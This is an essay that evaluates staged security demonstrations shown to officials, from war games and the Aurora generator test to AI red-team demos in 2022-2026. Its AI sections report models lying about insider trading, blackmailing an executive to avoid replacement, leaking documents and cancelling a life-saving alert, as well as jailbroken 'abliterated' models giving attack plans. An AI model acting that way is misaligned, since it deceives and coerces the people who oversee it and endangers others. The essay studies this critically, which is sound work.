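The Navy may have learned more than the command did. In January 2008, after five Iranian patrol boats had manoeuvred around three American warships in the Strait of Hormuz, senior officers told Shanker that the game and later studies had drawn attention to Iran's small boats and helped prepare commanders. Van Riper disagreed and said the military had never properly acknowledged the lessons. The officers had a motive to say they had listened. They had also had an earlier warning about small boats in October 2000, when one full of explosives killed 17 sailors on the destroyer *Cole* in Yemen.

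The argument resumed in 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Just Security's *What A War Game Already Told Us About Iran* presents Van Riper's report as an accurate forecast. Iran closed the strait, and its provincial commands fought on without central orders, much as his forces had been meant to. But the war began with American and Israeli strikes that, according to the article, destroyed most of Iran's conventional fleet before it could leave port. The war supported Van Riper's general view of how a weaker enemy would fight, but it did not include the kind of attack that made the game famous, a surprise strike that sinks a carrier group in ten minutes.

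### The Aurora generator test, 2007

Engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory avoided most arguments about scripts by breaking a real machine. On 4 March 2007, in a test funded by the Department of Homeland Security, they attacked a 27-ton diesel generator connected to the laboratory's power grid. Officials from Homeland Security, the Department of Energy and the electricity industry watched on screens.

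The attack exploited the need for a generator's alternating current to rise and fall in step with the grid's. If someone opens the circuit breaker between them, the generator loses its load, speeds up and is out of step within a fraction of a second. If the breaker then closes, the grid wrenches the heavy spinning rotor back into line. A device called a protective relay normally prevents this, but it waits briefly before acting to avoid tripping at every small disturbance. The engineers remotely changed the relay's instructions so that it opened and closed the breaker within that delay. The generator jumped, shed parts and stopped in a cloud of smoke. The test lasted about three minutes only because the engineers paused between reconnections to inspect the damage.

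The experiment was intended for the power companies, which owned the machines and would have to pay for any repairs. On 21 June the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the industry's reliability rules, sent them a non-binding advisory with recommended precautions. The public saw the experiment on 26 September, when CNN broadcast the video.

Power engineers accepted that the machine had broken but doubted that an attacker could do the same. An intruder would have to reach the right relay, get past its passwords and know the equipment well. Mark Zeller and colleagues at Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, which makes such relays, argued that existing devices, properly set, already protected generators against this kind of reconnection. Supporters of the test replied that the relay was itself a computer, and that an intruder who controlled it could switch off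 the protection too. Both points are sound. The test proved that commands alone could wreck a large machine, which many engineers had not believed. It provided very little evidence about how many machines an outsider could reach, or whether he could black out a region, because the engineers had started with the access they needed.

Congress was angrier about the response than about the vulnerability. James Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat who chaired the responsible House subcommittee, held a hearing in October 2007 where NERC gave a reassuring account of the industry's progress. At a second hearing, in May 2008, members accused NERC of having misled them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees NERC, had questioned roughly thirty utilities and found that some had done far more than others. Langevin called the effort a "disorganized, ineffective response" and suggested that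 the country might need a different body to do NERC's job.

The commission approved compulsory cybersecurity standards for the industry in January 2008, but NERC had submitted them in 2006, before the Aurora test. The standards let each company decide which of its assets were critical. In April 2009, two years after the test, Michael Assante, who had led the Aurora work and then become NERC's chief security officer, wrote to the companies that only 29% of those that owned or operated power stations had identified even one critical asset. The rest had in effect declared themselves exempt. Assante's letter is good evidence that the video had not persuaded most of the people it was meant for.

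They had an understandable excuse, because Homeland Security restricted the technical details. An engineer at a small utility had a dramatic film and a list of precautions, but not enough information to judge whether his own equipment was at risk. In October 2010 NERC sent a fuller alert and required companies to report regularly on what they had done about it. In July 2014 Homeland Security accidentally released about 840 pages about the test in response to a request for records on Operation Aurora, an unrelated Chinese hacking campaign against Google.

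### The simulated New York blackout and the bill of 2012

By 2012 the Obama administration wanted a law that would reach beyond the power companies. The Cybersecurity Act, which Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins introduced in the Senate that February, would have let Homeland Security set security requirements for the companies that ran the country's most important infrastructure. At a closed briefing in the Capitol on 7 March, officials took senators from both parties through a simulated cyberattack on New York City's electricity during a summer heatwave. Janet Napolitano, the secretary of homeland security, and Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, were among the presenters.

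This was the most openly political of the four events. The audience was the hundred senators who would vote on the bill, and a White House spokeswoman said afterwards that the purpose was to help them appreciate the new legal powers the government needed. Mary Landrieu, a Louisiana Democrat, found the scenario very compelling, but she already supported the bill.

Opponents hardly disputed the blackout scenario. John McCain and other Republicans had introduced a rival bill six days earlier, so they also accepted that there was a danger. They wanted companies and the government to share information about attacks, but objected to giving Homeland Security power over private business. The US Chamber of Commerce took the same view and lobbied hard. The simulation did not address their objection, because it showed what an attack might do but not whether federal standards would prevent one. Electricity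 was also a poor choice of target, because it was one of the few industries that already had compulsory cybersecurity standards.

In response, the bill's sponsors weakened it in July, replacing the compulsory standards with voluntary ones and offering companies legal protection for adopting them. President Obama supported the new version in the *Wall Street Journal* on 20 July. He described a second scenario, taken from an exercise his cabinet had played in June, in which trains derailed and water plants shut down. On 2 August the bill got 52 votes to 46, eight short of the 60 it needed to go forward. Five Republicans voted for it.

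Real attacks in the next few months did not persuade the Senate either. In mid-August malicious software wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and in September attackers began to overload the websites of large American banks. Leon Panetta, the secretary of defense, cited both in October when he warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". The Senate voted again on 14 November, and the bill failed by 51 to 47. A more realistic simulation in March would probably not have saved the bill, since actual damage abroad and at home did not gain the sponsors a single vote.

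Obama then used the powers he already had. In Executive Order 13636, signed on 12 February 2013, he told agencies to give companies more information about threats, and told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write a voluntary set of security practices with the industries concerned. The institute published this Cybersecurity Framework exactly a year later, so it was in use by March 2014, two years after the simulation. It meets the test of lasting change, because the institute has revised it twice since and organisations in many countries follow it. But the order came about because the bill had failed. The White House had begun drafting it within weeks of the August vote, and the officials who wrote it were on the same side as those who had staged the blackout, so they needed no persuading. In December 2015, after intruders had stolen the personnel records of more than 20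 million people from the federal government, Congress passed a law on sharing information about cyberattacks that was much closer to McCain's bill than to Lieberman's.

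## AI demonstrations for officials from 2022 to 2025

Ten years after the simulated New York blackout, specialists were staging warnings about artificial intelligence. The first to attract wide official notice came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in Raleigh, North Carolina. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, helps to run a regular conference on science that could affect the bans on chemical and biological weapons. The organisers of the 2021 meeting invited the company to explain how someone could misuse drug-discovery AI. Its scientists had never considered the question, so they tried to misuse the technology themselves.

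### Forty thousand molecules

The firm had software that proposed new molecules and scored them with models trained on data about known ones. The software normally penalised molecules that looked poisonous, but for the experiment the team made it favour them. In under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many unfamiliar molecules, some of which the models rated as more toxic than any publicly known agent. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that a 2015 Mac was powerful enough to do this. The team made none of the substances and did not narrow down the list.

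Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of the firm published the result with two arms-control specialists in March 2022, leaving out the details of the method. In the slides for a later talk, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins lists the people who got in touch after publication. The White House science office and the National Security Council were the first, in March. In June there was a talk in Paris to the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. The Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction asked for a presentation, and the FBI called. The list contains only talks, calls, trips and offers to work together, so it is evidence of attention but not of lasting change.

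The experiment proved less than many headlines suggested. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computer methods in drug design, notes that the team showed how easily someone could misuse such software, but did not show that the molecules were toxic, because nobody had tested them. The software did generate VX, whose exact structure the team had not entered. This suggests that the predictions had some value, although the team had steered the software towards substances of that kind.

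Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to turn theory into practice. She thought it could be premature to regulate the software before anyone had shown that it would help. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* listed practical obstacles, such as raw materials, stability and manufacturing, which it said also partly explained why AI had not yet produced miracle drugs. The comparison is imperfect because a drug, unlike a poison, must also be safe.

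Scientists at Spiez made a more damaging point in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022). They called the experiment a wake-up call but noted that older chemical weapons were still easier to make than new ones, because chemists already know how to make them. One of the scientists, Cédric Invernizzi, also co-wrote the original paper, so the criticism was hardly hostile.

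Ekins later said he wondered whether his team should have done the work at all. Nobody can withdraw an idea once it is published, whereas administrators can repair a network after a red team breaks into it. The team had tried to limit the harm by cutting parts of the paper, and the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more. As with Eligible Receiver, this caution made the result harder for outsiders to check.

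### A box of test tubes at the White House

In the spring of 2023, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, carried a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube into the office building beside the West Wing. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reported that the box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a pandemic if someone assembled them correctly, and that the recipe had come from an AI chatbot. Casagrande headed Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had asked Gryphon to act as a red team and find out what information an attacker could get from its models. Anthropic left Casagrande free to brief the government on the results.

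*Biological weapons from AI?* (Chemjobber, 2024), a post on a chemist's blog, quotes more of the article. Kevin Esvelt, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had bought synthetic DNA for one of the pathogens that Claude suggested. The DNA was not infectious without further laboratory work.

Like the tape recordings that Sare played in 1997, the box needed no technical explanation. The recordings were direct evidence of the failure they illustrated, but the tubes were direct evidence for only half of Casagrande's argument. They showed that someone could buy the material, not that a chatbot had made this easier, since the tubes would have looked the same if he had taken his shopping list from a textbook. Even the purchase is ambiguous, because a careful supplier would have had good reason to trust a professor at MIT.

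"God it's easy to fool non-scientists," wrote the blogger Chemjobber, adding that Casagrande might as well have brought a raw steak. The blogger also argued that libraries would help a would-be attacker more than ChatGPT would. The steak comparison is unfair, since DNA for a particular pathogen is much closer to something dangerous. But the hardest work comes after buying the DNA, and few of the officials in the room could have judged how hard it was.

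Casagrande was more careful in writing. In December 2023 he took part in a Senate forum on AI. *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023) describes how his team asked the models several dozen questions about the stages of a biological attack, each at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time. An expert could pick out the right answer more easily than a novice, so this finding is stronger evidence that the models could help experts than that they could help novices.

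Casagrande's team also tested versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier, which did significantly worse. He inferred that the next generation would make fewer mistakes. He wrote that a study done a year earlier would probably have concluded that the risk was low. He added that the red-team work could not show whether the information was enough to cause harm, or whether an attacker could have found it as easily with a search engine.

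#### The executive order and what survived of it

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, about six months after the briefing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, remarked on how much biology it contained for an order about AI. Developers had to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequences the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The order also aimed to make federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened their orders, which would help close the gap that Casagrande had demonstrated with his box.

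The briefing probably made officials more willing to treat AI and DNA screening as one problem, but the order would very likely have covered both without it. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, wrote that the box "sent a powerful message to security officials", but they did not trace a particular provision to it. The order's timing and subject are consistent with some influence. But the health department had published voluntary guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010 and was already revising it in 2022. Officials could also have heard Gryphon's findings another way, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described research of this kind to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023. The lower reporting threshold also applied to specialised biological models, not to chatbots like Claude.

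President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts that a new order three days later effectively ended the requirements for safety testing. The DNA provision, the policy closest to what was in the tubes, outlasted those requirements. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which had helped to stage Dark Winter, an order of May 2025 renewed the condition on federal funding, and the administration's AI plan that summer called for enforcement instead of relying on the word of suppliers and researchers.

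The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Biden's White House had built a biosecurity team of as many as 30 people, and that staffing cuts early in Trump's second term depleted its expertise. By August 2026, the White House was trying to strengthen its safeguards again, and officials were increasingly worried that AI could make it easier to create deadly pathogens.

### Studies with control groups

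Critics of both the molecule and test-tube demonstrations objected that getting an answer from a model is not the same as having a weapon. Just as the million deaths projected in Dark Winter depended on an assumed rate of infection, the danger here depends on assuming that people can act on what a model tells them. To test that assumption, researchers have to give some people a model and similar people only the internet, then compare the results.

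RAND ran such an experiment in 2023 with Gryphon's help, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published another in January 2024. Anthropic included one in its safety report on Claude Opus 4, a model it released in May 2025. Participants in all three wrote answers or plans. Hong and colleagues instead had 153 novices do laboratory tasks that model part of the work of producing a virus (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, February 2026).

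| Study | Participants | Result with AI compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Small teams planning an attack on paper | No significant difference in how workable the plans were |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answering questions | Accuracy higher by 0.88 and 0.25 points out of 10, which could be chance |
| Anthropic, 2025 | People with little expertise, planning on paper | Average score of 63% against 25% |
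| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices in a laboratory | 5.2% against 6.6% completed the core tasks, which could be chance |

In his Senate statement, Casagrande said RAND had found that teams with a chatbot planned the operational side of an attack significantly better, but not the science. He warned that the finding was preliminary because there were so few teams. RAND's final report, a month later, found no significant difference overall. None of these comparisons existed when Casagrande carried his box into the White House, and the first two to appear would have given a sceptic there good reason to hesitate.

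By 2025 both the models and the plans had improved. War on the Rocks (2026) cited Anthropic's finding, together with OpenAI's report that its o3 model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, as proof that the danger was no longer speculative. Anthropic was more guarded about its result, saying only that it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold for dangerous help with biology. It introduced stricter safeguards for that reason.

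The laboratory trial is the most direct test of the objection, and it mostly supports the sceptics. Four of the 77 novices with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the other group, but that difference could also be due to chance. The researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which means it could have hindered novices or helped them a lot.

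Because only nine people finished, the trial could have missed a moderate effect on the whole sequence. It also provides little evidence about trained scientists, who worried Casagrande as well, or about the much stronger models released since mid-2025. Its results are still hard to reconcile with Hersman and Nelson, who wrote in the same month that the tubes had shown how rapidly AI had "collapsed" the barriers to making biological weapons, because the practical barriers largely remained for novices using the models of 2025.

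### The insider trader at Bletchley Park

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, members of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce showed participants a different kind of danger, a model that misbehaved without being asked to. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation and Taskforce partner, had designed the test. It used GPT-4, which then powered the paid version of ChatGPT.

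GPT-4 acted as an automated trader, called "Alpha" according to Fortune (2023), for an invented firm, WhiteStone Inc. According to the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*, fictional employees told it in messages that the firm was struggling and that another company was expecting a merger, which was not public knowledge. They also said that trading on such information was illegal, and the model acknowledged that it should not do so. After another message about the firm's troubles, it wrote that the risk of not acting seemed greater than the risk of insider trading, and bought the shares. When someone asked whether it had used the information, the model denied it.

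The company, the money and the trade were fictional, but the model was real and already available to the public. The researchers chose the pressures on the model but did not write its reply. This made the demonstration harder to dismiss than a scripted exercise.

Apollo Research had also chosen which scenario to show, as its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, openly acknowledged. He told the BBC that his team had to look for a while before finding a case like this, which he called "a little bit soothing", and that models would not act this way in most situations. He said the behaviour was "not consistent or strategic in any sense" and more of an accident. Apollo Research's *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK’s AI Safety Summit* (2023), however, describes the behaviour as occurring "consistently" and uses "strategic" in its title. Both accounts can be true if the model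 usually lied in this one scenario but had no wider plan to mislead anyone. An official who saw only the finished demonstration could easily have come away with the more alarming account.

Three months later, Ian Hogarth, who chaired the Taskforce, wrote in *AI Safety Institute* (2024) that the demonstrations and a government paper on AI risks had led nine leading AI companies to agree to let governments test their next models. He wrote that they had also led the government to turn the Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute.

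The demonstrations at Bletchley can have had little influence on the decision to create the institute, because the prime minister had announced it on 26 October (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*), six days before anyone there saw the simulated trader. They could a little more plausibly have influenced the agreement on testing, which the government announced on the second day of the summit. But three of the leading companies had already promised Britain early access to their models in June, and governments are unlikely to have settled terms with nine companies overnight. A week after the summit, its lead organiser, Matt Clifford, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee what he considered its significant accomplishments (*Oral evidence*, 2023). He named the shared declaration, a scientific report, the testing agreement and the promise of two more summits, but not the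 demonstrations.

Unlike Hamre, who in 1997 was a sceptic with power over the budget, the guests at Bletchley had come to discuss AI safety, and their host had already committed himself. The demonstration may have helped them picture the risk, but there is no sign that it changed any decision.

### Blackmail in invented companies

The best-known AI demonstration of 2025 began as an ordinary safety test. In May, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4, acting as an assistant at a fictional company, had often tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. In June, *Agentic Misalignment*, by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, extended the experiment to 16 models from several companies. The report was written for researchers and the public, so it was not strictly a staged demonstration, but people trying to persuade governments soon used it as one.

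In the main scenario, the researchers gave a model control of a company's email and the goal of promoting American industry. Reading the messages, it learned that an executive meant to shut it down at five o'clock that afternoon and that he was having an affair. It could then send whatever it liked. The researchers ran the scenario many times and counted how often each model threatened to expose him:

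- Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs.
- OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%.
- The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79%.

Telling the models not to do such things reduced the blackmail but did not stop it. In other scenarios, models leaked confidential documents to a competitor. In the most extreme scenario, many cancelled an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life.

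Critics understandably called the set-up contrived. A few emails gave the model a motive and a means for blackmail, and the scenario contained very little else. Anthropic had said in May that Claude Opus 4 usually tried milder methods when it could, such as pleading with managers, and that the researchers had designed the scenario to leave only blackmail or acceptance. The scenario also resembled the plot of a novel, so a model trained on a great deal of fiction might simply have continued the story.

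The most thorough criticism of this line of research came from scientists at the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, people thought she had invented a phrase. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with his own chimpanzee and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the animal, Nim. Researchers in the field had relied on striking anecdotes, lacked control conditions and badly wanted a particular answer.

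Summerfield and colleagues saw the same weaknesses in studies of AI "scheming", which means secretly pursuing goals that people did not intend. Their examples included the blackmail test and an experiment that matches the insider trading demonstration at Bletchley. The institute had grown out of the Taskforce that gave that demonstration, so its staff were now questioning the kind of evidence their predecessors had shown ministers. They wrote that they wanted stricter methods because they took the danger seriously.

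The June experiments partly meet these criticisms because Lynch and colleagues used more than one transcript and included a control condition. When they removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's, the blackmail almost disappeared, so at least one of these was causing most of it.

The criticism about language is harder to answer. *Agentic Misalignment* attributed the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning", in a passage that *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints. The researchers based this claim on the reasoning the models wrote out before acting. Summerfield and colleagues note that experts dispute whether such text reflects how a model reaches its answer.

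Lynch and colleagues largely conceded that their scenario was contrived. They wrote that they had deliberately limited the models' options, that putting so many important facts side by side might have made blackmail unusually obvious, and that they knew of no such behaviour in real use. They defended the scenario as a test of whether the behaviour can occur at all, before companies give models more freedom and more access to private information. This is a good answer to the objection that the scenario was unlikely, because one clear case is enough to show that the models' safety training does not reliably prevent blackmail.

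People often quote the percentages in a way that is not justified. The 96% is the share of runs that ended in blackmail in a scenario built to produce it, and it does not measure how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. The Defense Science Board made a similar mistake in 1996, when it treated the share of test attacks that succeeded as the share of systems that were vulnerable.

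Another worry was that the models knew they were being tested and were playing along. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether its situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that the scenario was a test. The opposite would be expected if the model had been acting out a story for the researchers. The result suggests that a model can look safer when it seems to recognise a test, although its statements about whether it is being tested may be as unreliable as the rest of its written reasoning.

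By July 2026, the experiment had become part of the case for regulation. A letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) after a real security breach cited it in asking the Trump administration for a clear, rules-based process for assessing the risks of advanced AI. The letter correctly said that the blackmail took place "in a controlled test setting". But the sentence that described the model as resorting to blackmail "when faced with retraining or replacement" did not mention that the researchers had left it only one other choice, accepting replacement.

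## Lawmakers and the NSA test AI models, April to June 2026

Between April and June 2026, American lawmakers saw two demonstrations of AI models and heard about a secret test. University researchers ran the first demonstration, Anthropic ran the second, and US intelligence agencies took part in the secret test. The three events concerned different dangers, but one news report soon treated the two demonstrations as one, and accounts of the secret test changed considerably as people repeated them.

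### The unguarded models of 22 April

The National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE) is a research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, supported by a grant from the Department of Homeland Security. On 22 April, its staff and students took laptops to Capitol Hill for a closed session held by the House Homeland Security Committee and open to all House members. NCITE (2026) reported that members and students typed questions about attacks and explosives into AI models, which answered in detail without refusing.

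Most of what is public about the session comes from the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026), a reprint of a Politico article. The presenters contrasted "censored" models, such as Claude and ChatGPT, with "abliterated" ones, whose refusal mechanism has been disabled. In their own research, they had asked one of each to plan an attack on that summer's America 250 celebration in Washington that would harm as many people as possible. The censored model refused, and the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions.

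Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the committee, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress. He told reporters that it "spit out an answer in under three seconds", with ways to find members and the best places to seize them. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, said the models had also answered a question about how to make a nuclear bomb.

The America 250 comparison supports only the claim that guardrails stop some requests and that people can get models without them. It provides little evidence about whether the answers were any good. A model writes wrong answers as quickly as right ones, so the three-second response time doesn't indicate quality. Few legislators could have checked an answer about a nuclear bomb, and the hardest part of building one is getting the nuclear material. Garbarino was better able to judge the answer to his own question because he knows where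 members of Congress spend their time. But much of a politician's schedule is public, and nobody seems to have compared the model's plan with what an hour of ordinary searching would produce. Casagrande's 2023 demonstration with a box of test tubes also lacked such a comparison.

The presenters withheld the names of the models, some American and some foreign. This avoided advertising the ones that complied most readily, but it also prevented outside experts from repeating the questions or telling whether the models were among the best available or several years old.

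August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, afterwards called the demonstration "very scary" and said that models needed guardrails. Guardrails are a poor remedy for the risk he was shown. Disabling a model's refusals in this way requires a copy of the model, and developers of open models publish copies that anyone can download. A law requiring companies to keep their guardrails would not affect the copies already in circulation. Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, was closer to the problem when he said that most of the tools were "readily off-the-shelf".

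Members said the session had given them new urgency about regulating AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. But Garbarino had already been holding private meetings with technology executives and discussing that work with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who introduced a bill for a federal AI framework soon after the session. Such a bill takes more than a few days to write, so the demonstration can hardly have prompted it.

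### Anthropic shows Mythos to the committee

In April Anthropic had unveiled Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. The company withheld it from the public and set up Project Glasswing to give selected organisations early access, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. In the same week as NCITE's session, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the committee's staff separate classified briefings on their new models.

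The members were briefed on 13 May. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* names the presenters as Logan Graham, from the Anthropic team that attacks the company's own models, and Josh Tilstra, from its national security policy staff. A committee aide told reporters that Mythos had run live and that members could watch it identify software vulnerabilities and reason about them. Garbarino later said, probably of the same session, that Anthropic had told the model to find a vulnerability in a bank and empty the accounts, "and then it went and did it". He added that the model could also repair the flaw. The bank was presumably a mock-up, though he did not say so.

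Three of the people with the most influence over any law on the subject could not attend: Ogles; Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat; and Delia Ramirez, the senior Democrat on Ogles's subcommittee. Ramirez's staff planned to brief her, and Ogles said he would hold a hearing.

Those who did attend drew a different lesson than the April audience had. The aide told Government Executive (*House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*) that the demonstration showed how urgently federal agencies needed access to such models to repair flaws before enemies used them. Members talked about keeping advanced chips from China and about water companies that could not afford good security. They also asked about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or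 autonomous weapons. CISA, the agency that defends civilian government networks, reportedly lacked full access to Mythos, while the NSA had it.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the reaction it got, because it was in a dispute over whether the government could use the same tool it was warning Congress about. The demonstration may have been accurate, but the company chose the task, and the accounts mention no independent expert who checked how much help the model received beforehand.

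#### How the two sessions became one

On 26 June, Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after ‘closed-door demo’ of new tech* (2026) described two separate sessions as a single demonstration of Mythos. It reported that Anthropic showed the model draining bank accounts and then "demonstrated far more nefarious uses", including a plan to kidnap a lawmaker. The kidnapping plan came from NCITE's session in April, three weeks before Anthropic's demonstration.

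The mistake was avoidable, because the article quotes the newsletter Punchbowl News, which had interviewed Garbarino and attributed the kidnapping plan to "one unspecified model". Punchbowl also gave the time as 30 seconds, ten times the figure Garbarino gave in April. He may have misremembered or been talking about a longer answer.

The error is more serious than a wrong date because readers of the merged version would believe that one system was unusually capable and would also answer anything. NCITE had shown models that would answer anything, but nobody reported that they were unusually capable. The unusually capable model was a separate one shown by Anthropic, and there were no reports that it would plan a kidnapping.

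### The classified test and its retellings

No lawmakers watched the third event. On 11 June, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, rather than the weeks one might have expected. Warner had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command.

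Warner was arguing for compulsory testing. Virtual Uncle's blog post *The NSA Didn't Say Mythos Hacked America* gives a longer version of his remarks. In it, he says "thank God it was Anthropic," praising the company for having let the government find out, and warns against relying on voluntary tests when the next such model might belong to a less ethical chief executive.

The Economist repeated the sentence about classified systems on 14 June in an article about restrictions on the model, according to The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* (2026). Social media users then claimed that the NSA had confirmed a breach, though it had announced nothing. Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* changed "our" classified systems to the NSA's. International Business Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems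 in Hours* also described a breach but added that no agency had confirmed the claim.

Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, tried to correct the impression. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* quotes him as writing that it would be a mistake to read the line literally, because the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions". He regretted leaving out the caveats, but he was giving his own judgement and did not claim to have seen the results.

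The best correction came on 23 June from an anonymous US official, who told the Associated Press that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together through Project Glasswing (*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The model identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but that did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

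A vulnerability is a flaw that might let an attacker in, and an exploit is a working way to use it. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can take minutes or prove impossible, depending on the flaw and the other defences around it. Warner's phrase "broke into" implies that Mythos exploited the flaws it found. The official's wording leaves open whether it did so later, so the two statements do not directly contradict each other. They differ more on scale, since "certain vulnerabilities" suggests far less than "almost all" systems.

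Neither account is first-hand evidence that an outsider can check. Warner was repeating a conversation from memory to support a policy, and the official had a reason to reassure people that the country's secrets were safe. Both agree that Mythos found flaws in classified systems within hours, but only Warner made the claim about "almost all" systems.

The word "hours" is also hard to interpret, because nobody has said how long the testers of 2026 spent preparing or what access they gave the model at the start. The NSA's team in 1997 needed four days for its attack, but it had prepared for three to four months. Classified networks are largely cut off from the internet, so an enemy with the same model would first have to find a way to reach them. The blog Virtual Uncle suggests that the NSA used replicas of its networks, which would be a sensible precaution, but it offers no evidence.

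The date of the test is unknown too. By mid-May, Warner had told Politico that Rudd had briefed him and Tom Cotton, the committee's Republican chairman, about Mythos. If Warner was quoting that briefing in June, the test took place before Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June and must have used an earlier version, Mythos Preview.

### The same agency, twenty-nine years later

The NSA took part in both the classified test and the 1997 exercise, Eligible Receiver. Cyber Command, which Rudd also leads, descends partly from the task force that followed Eligible Receiver. But the people who heard the results of the two exercises were in very different positions.

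| Event | Who ran it | Who saw or heard the results | What they could inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible Receiver, 1997 | NSA red team, with the Joint Staff's authority | Senior officers and Hamre | Photographs, tape recordings and their own damaged systems |
| Unguarded models, April 2026 | University researchers on a federal grant | House members | Answers to their own questions, without the models' names |
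| Mythos demonstration, May 2026 | Anthropic | Members of one House committee | A live run that the company had set up |
| Classified test, 2026 | Anthropic and US intelligence agencies | Warner, through Rudd | Nothing that anyone has described in public |

Warner's post entitles him to ask for evidence in a secure room, and he may have seen some as good as the recordings of 1997, but he has mentioned only what Rudd told him. The public has even less, because no agency has released a report, a date, a list of systems or a count of the flaws, and the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to the Associated Press. People who doubted Eligible Receiver in 1998 at least had the testimony of Minihan, the NSA's director, who described the exercise on the record.

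None of the three events of 2026 is known to have won over a powerful sceptic, the way the 1997 briefing won over Hamre. Warner used the test to support stricter rules, and Garbarino was already studying the subject. The closest case is David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulations that suited it, but in June 2026 he called a security problem with one of the company's models serious. He was responding to a report from Amazon, and he is not known to have seen either demonstration or known about the test.

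The NSA had something to gain in both periods. Minihan wanted a larger budget. By the time Warner spoke, a presidential order had put Rudd's agency in charge of deciding which AI models were powerful enough to need special handling, and according to CyberScoop, the administration's agencies had been fighting over who would test AI models. Rudd therefore stood to benefit if senators thought the models were formidable. That is a reason to want the results in writing, though it isn't evidence that he invented them.

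### The executive order of 2 June

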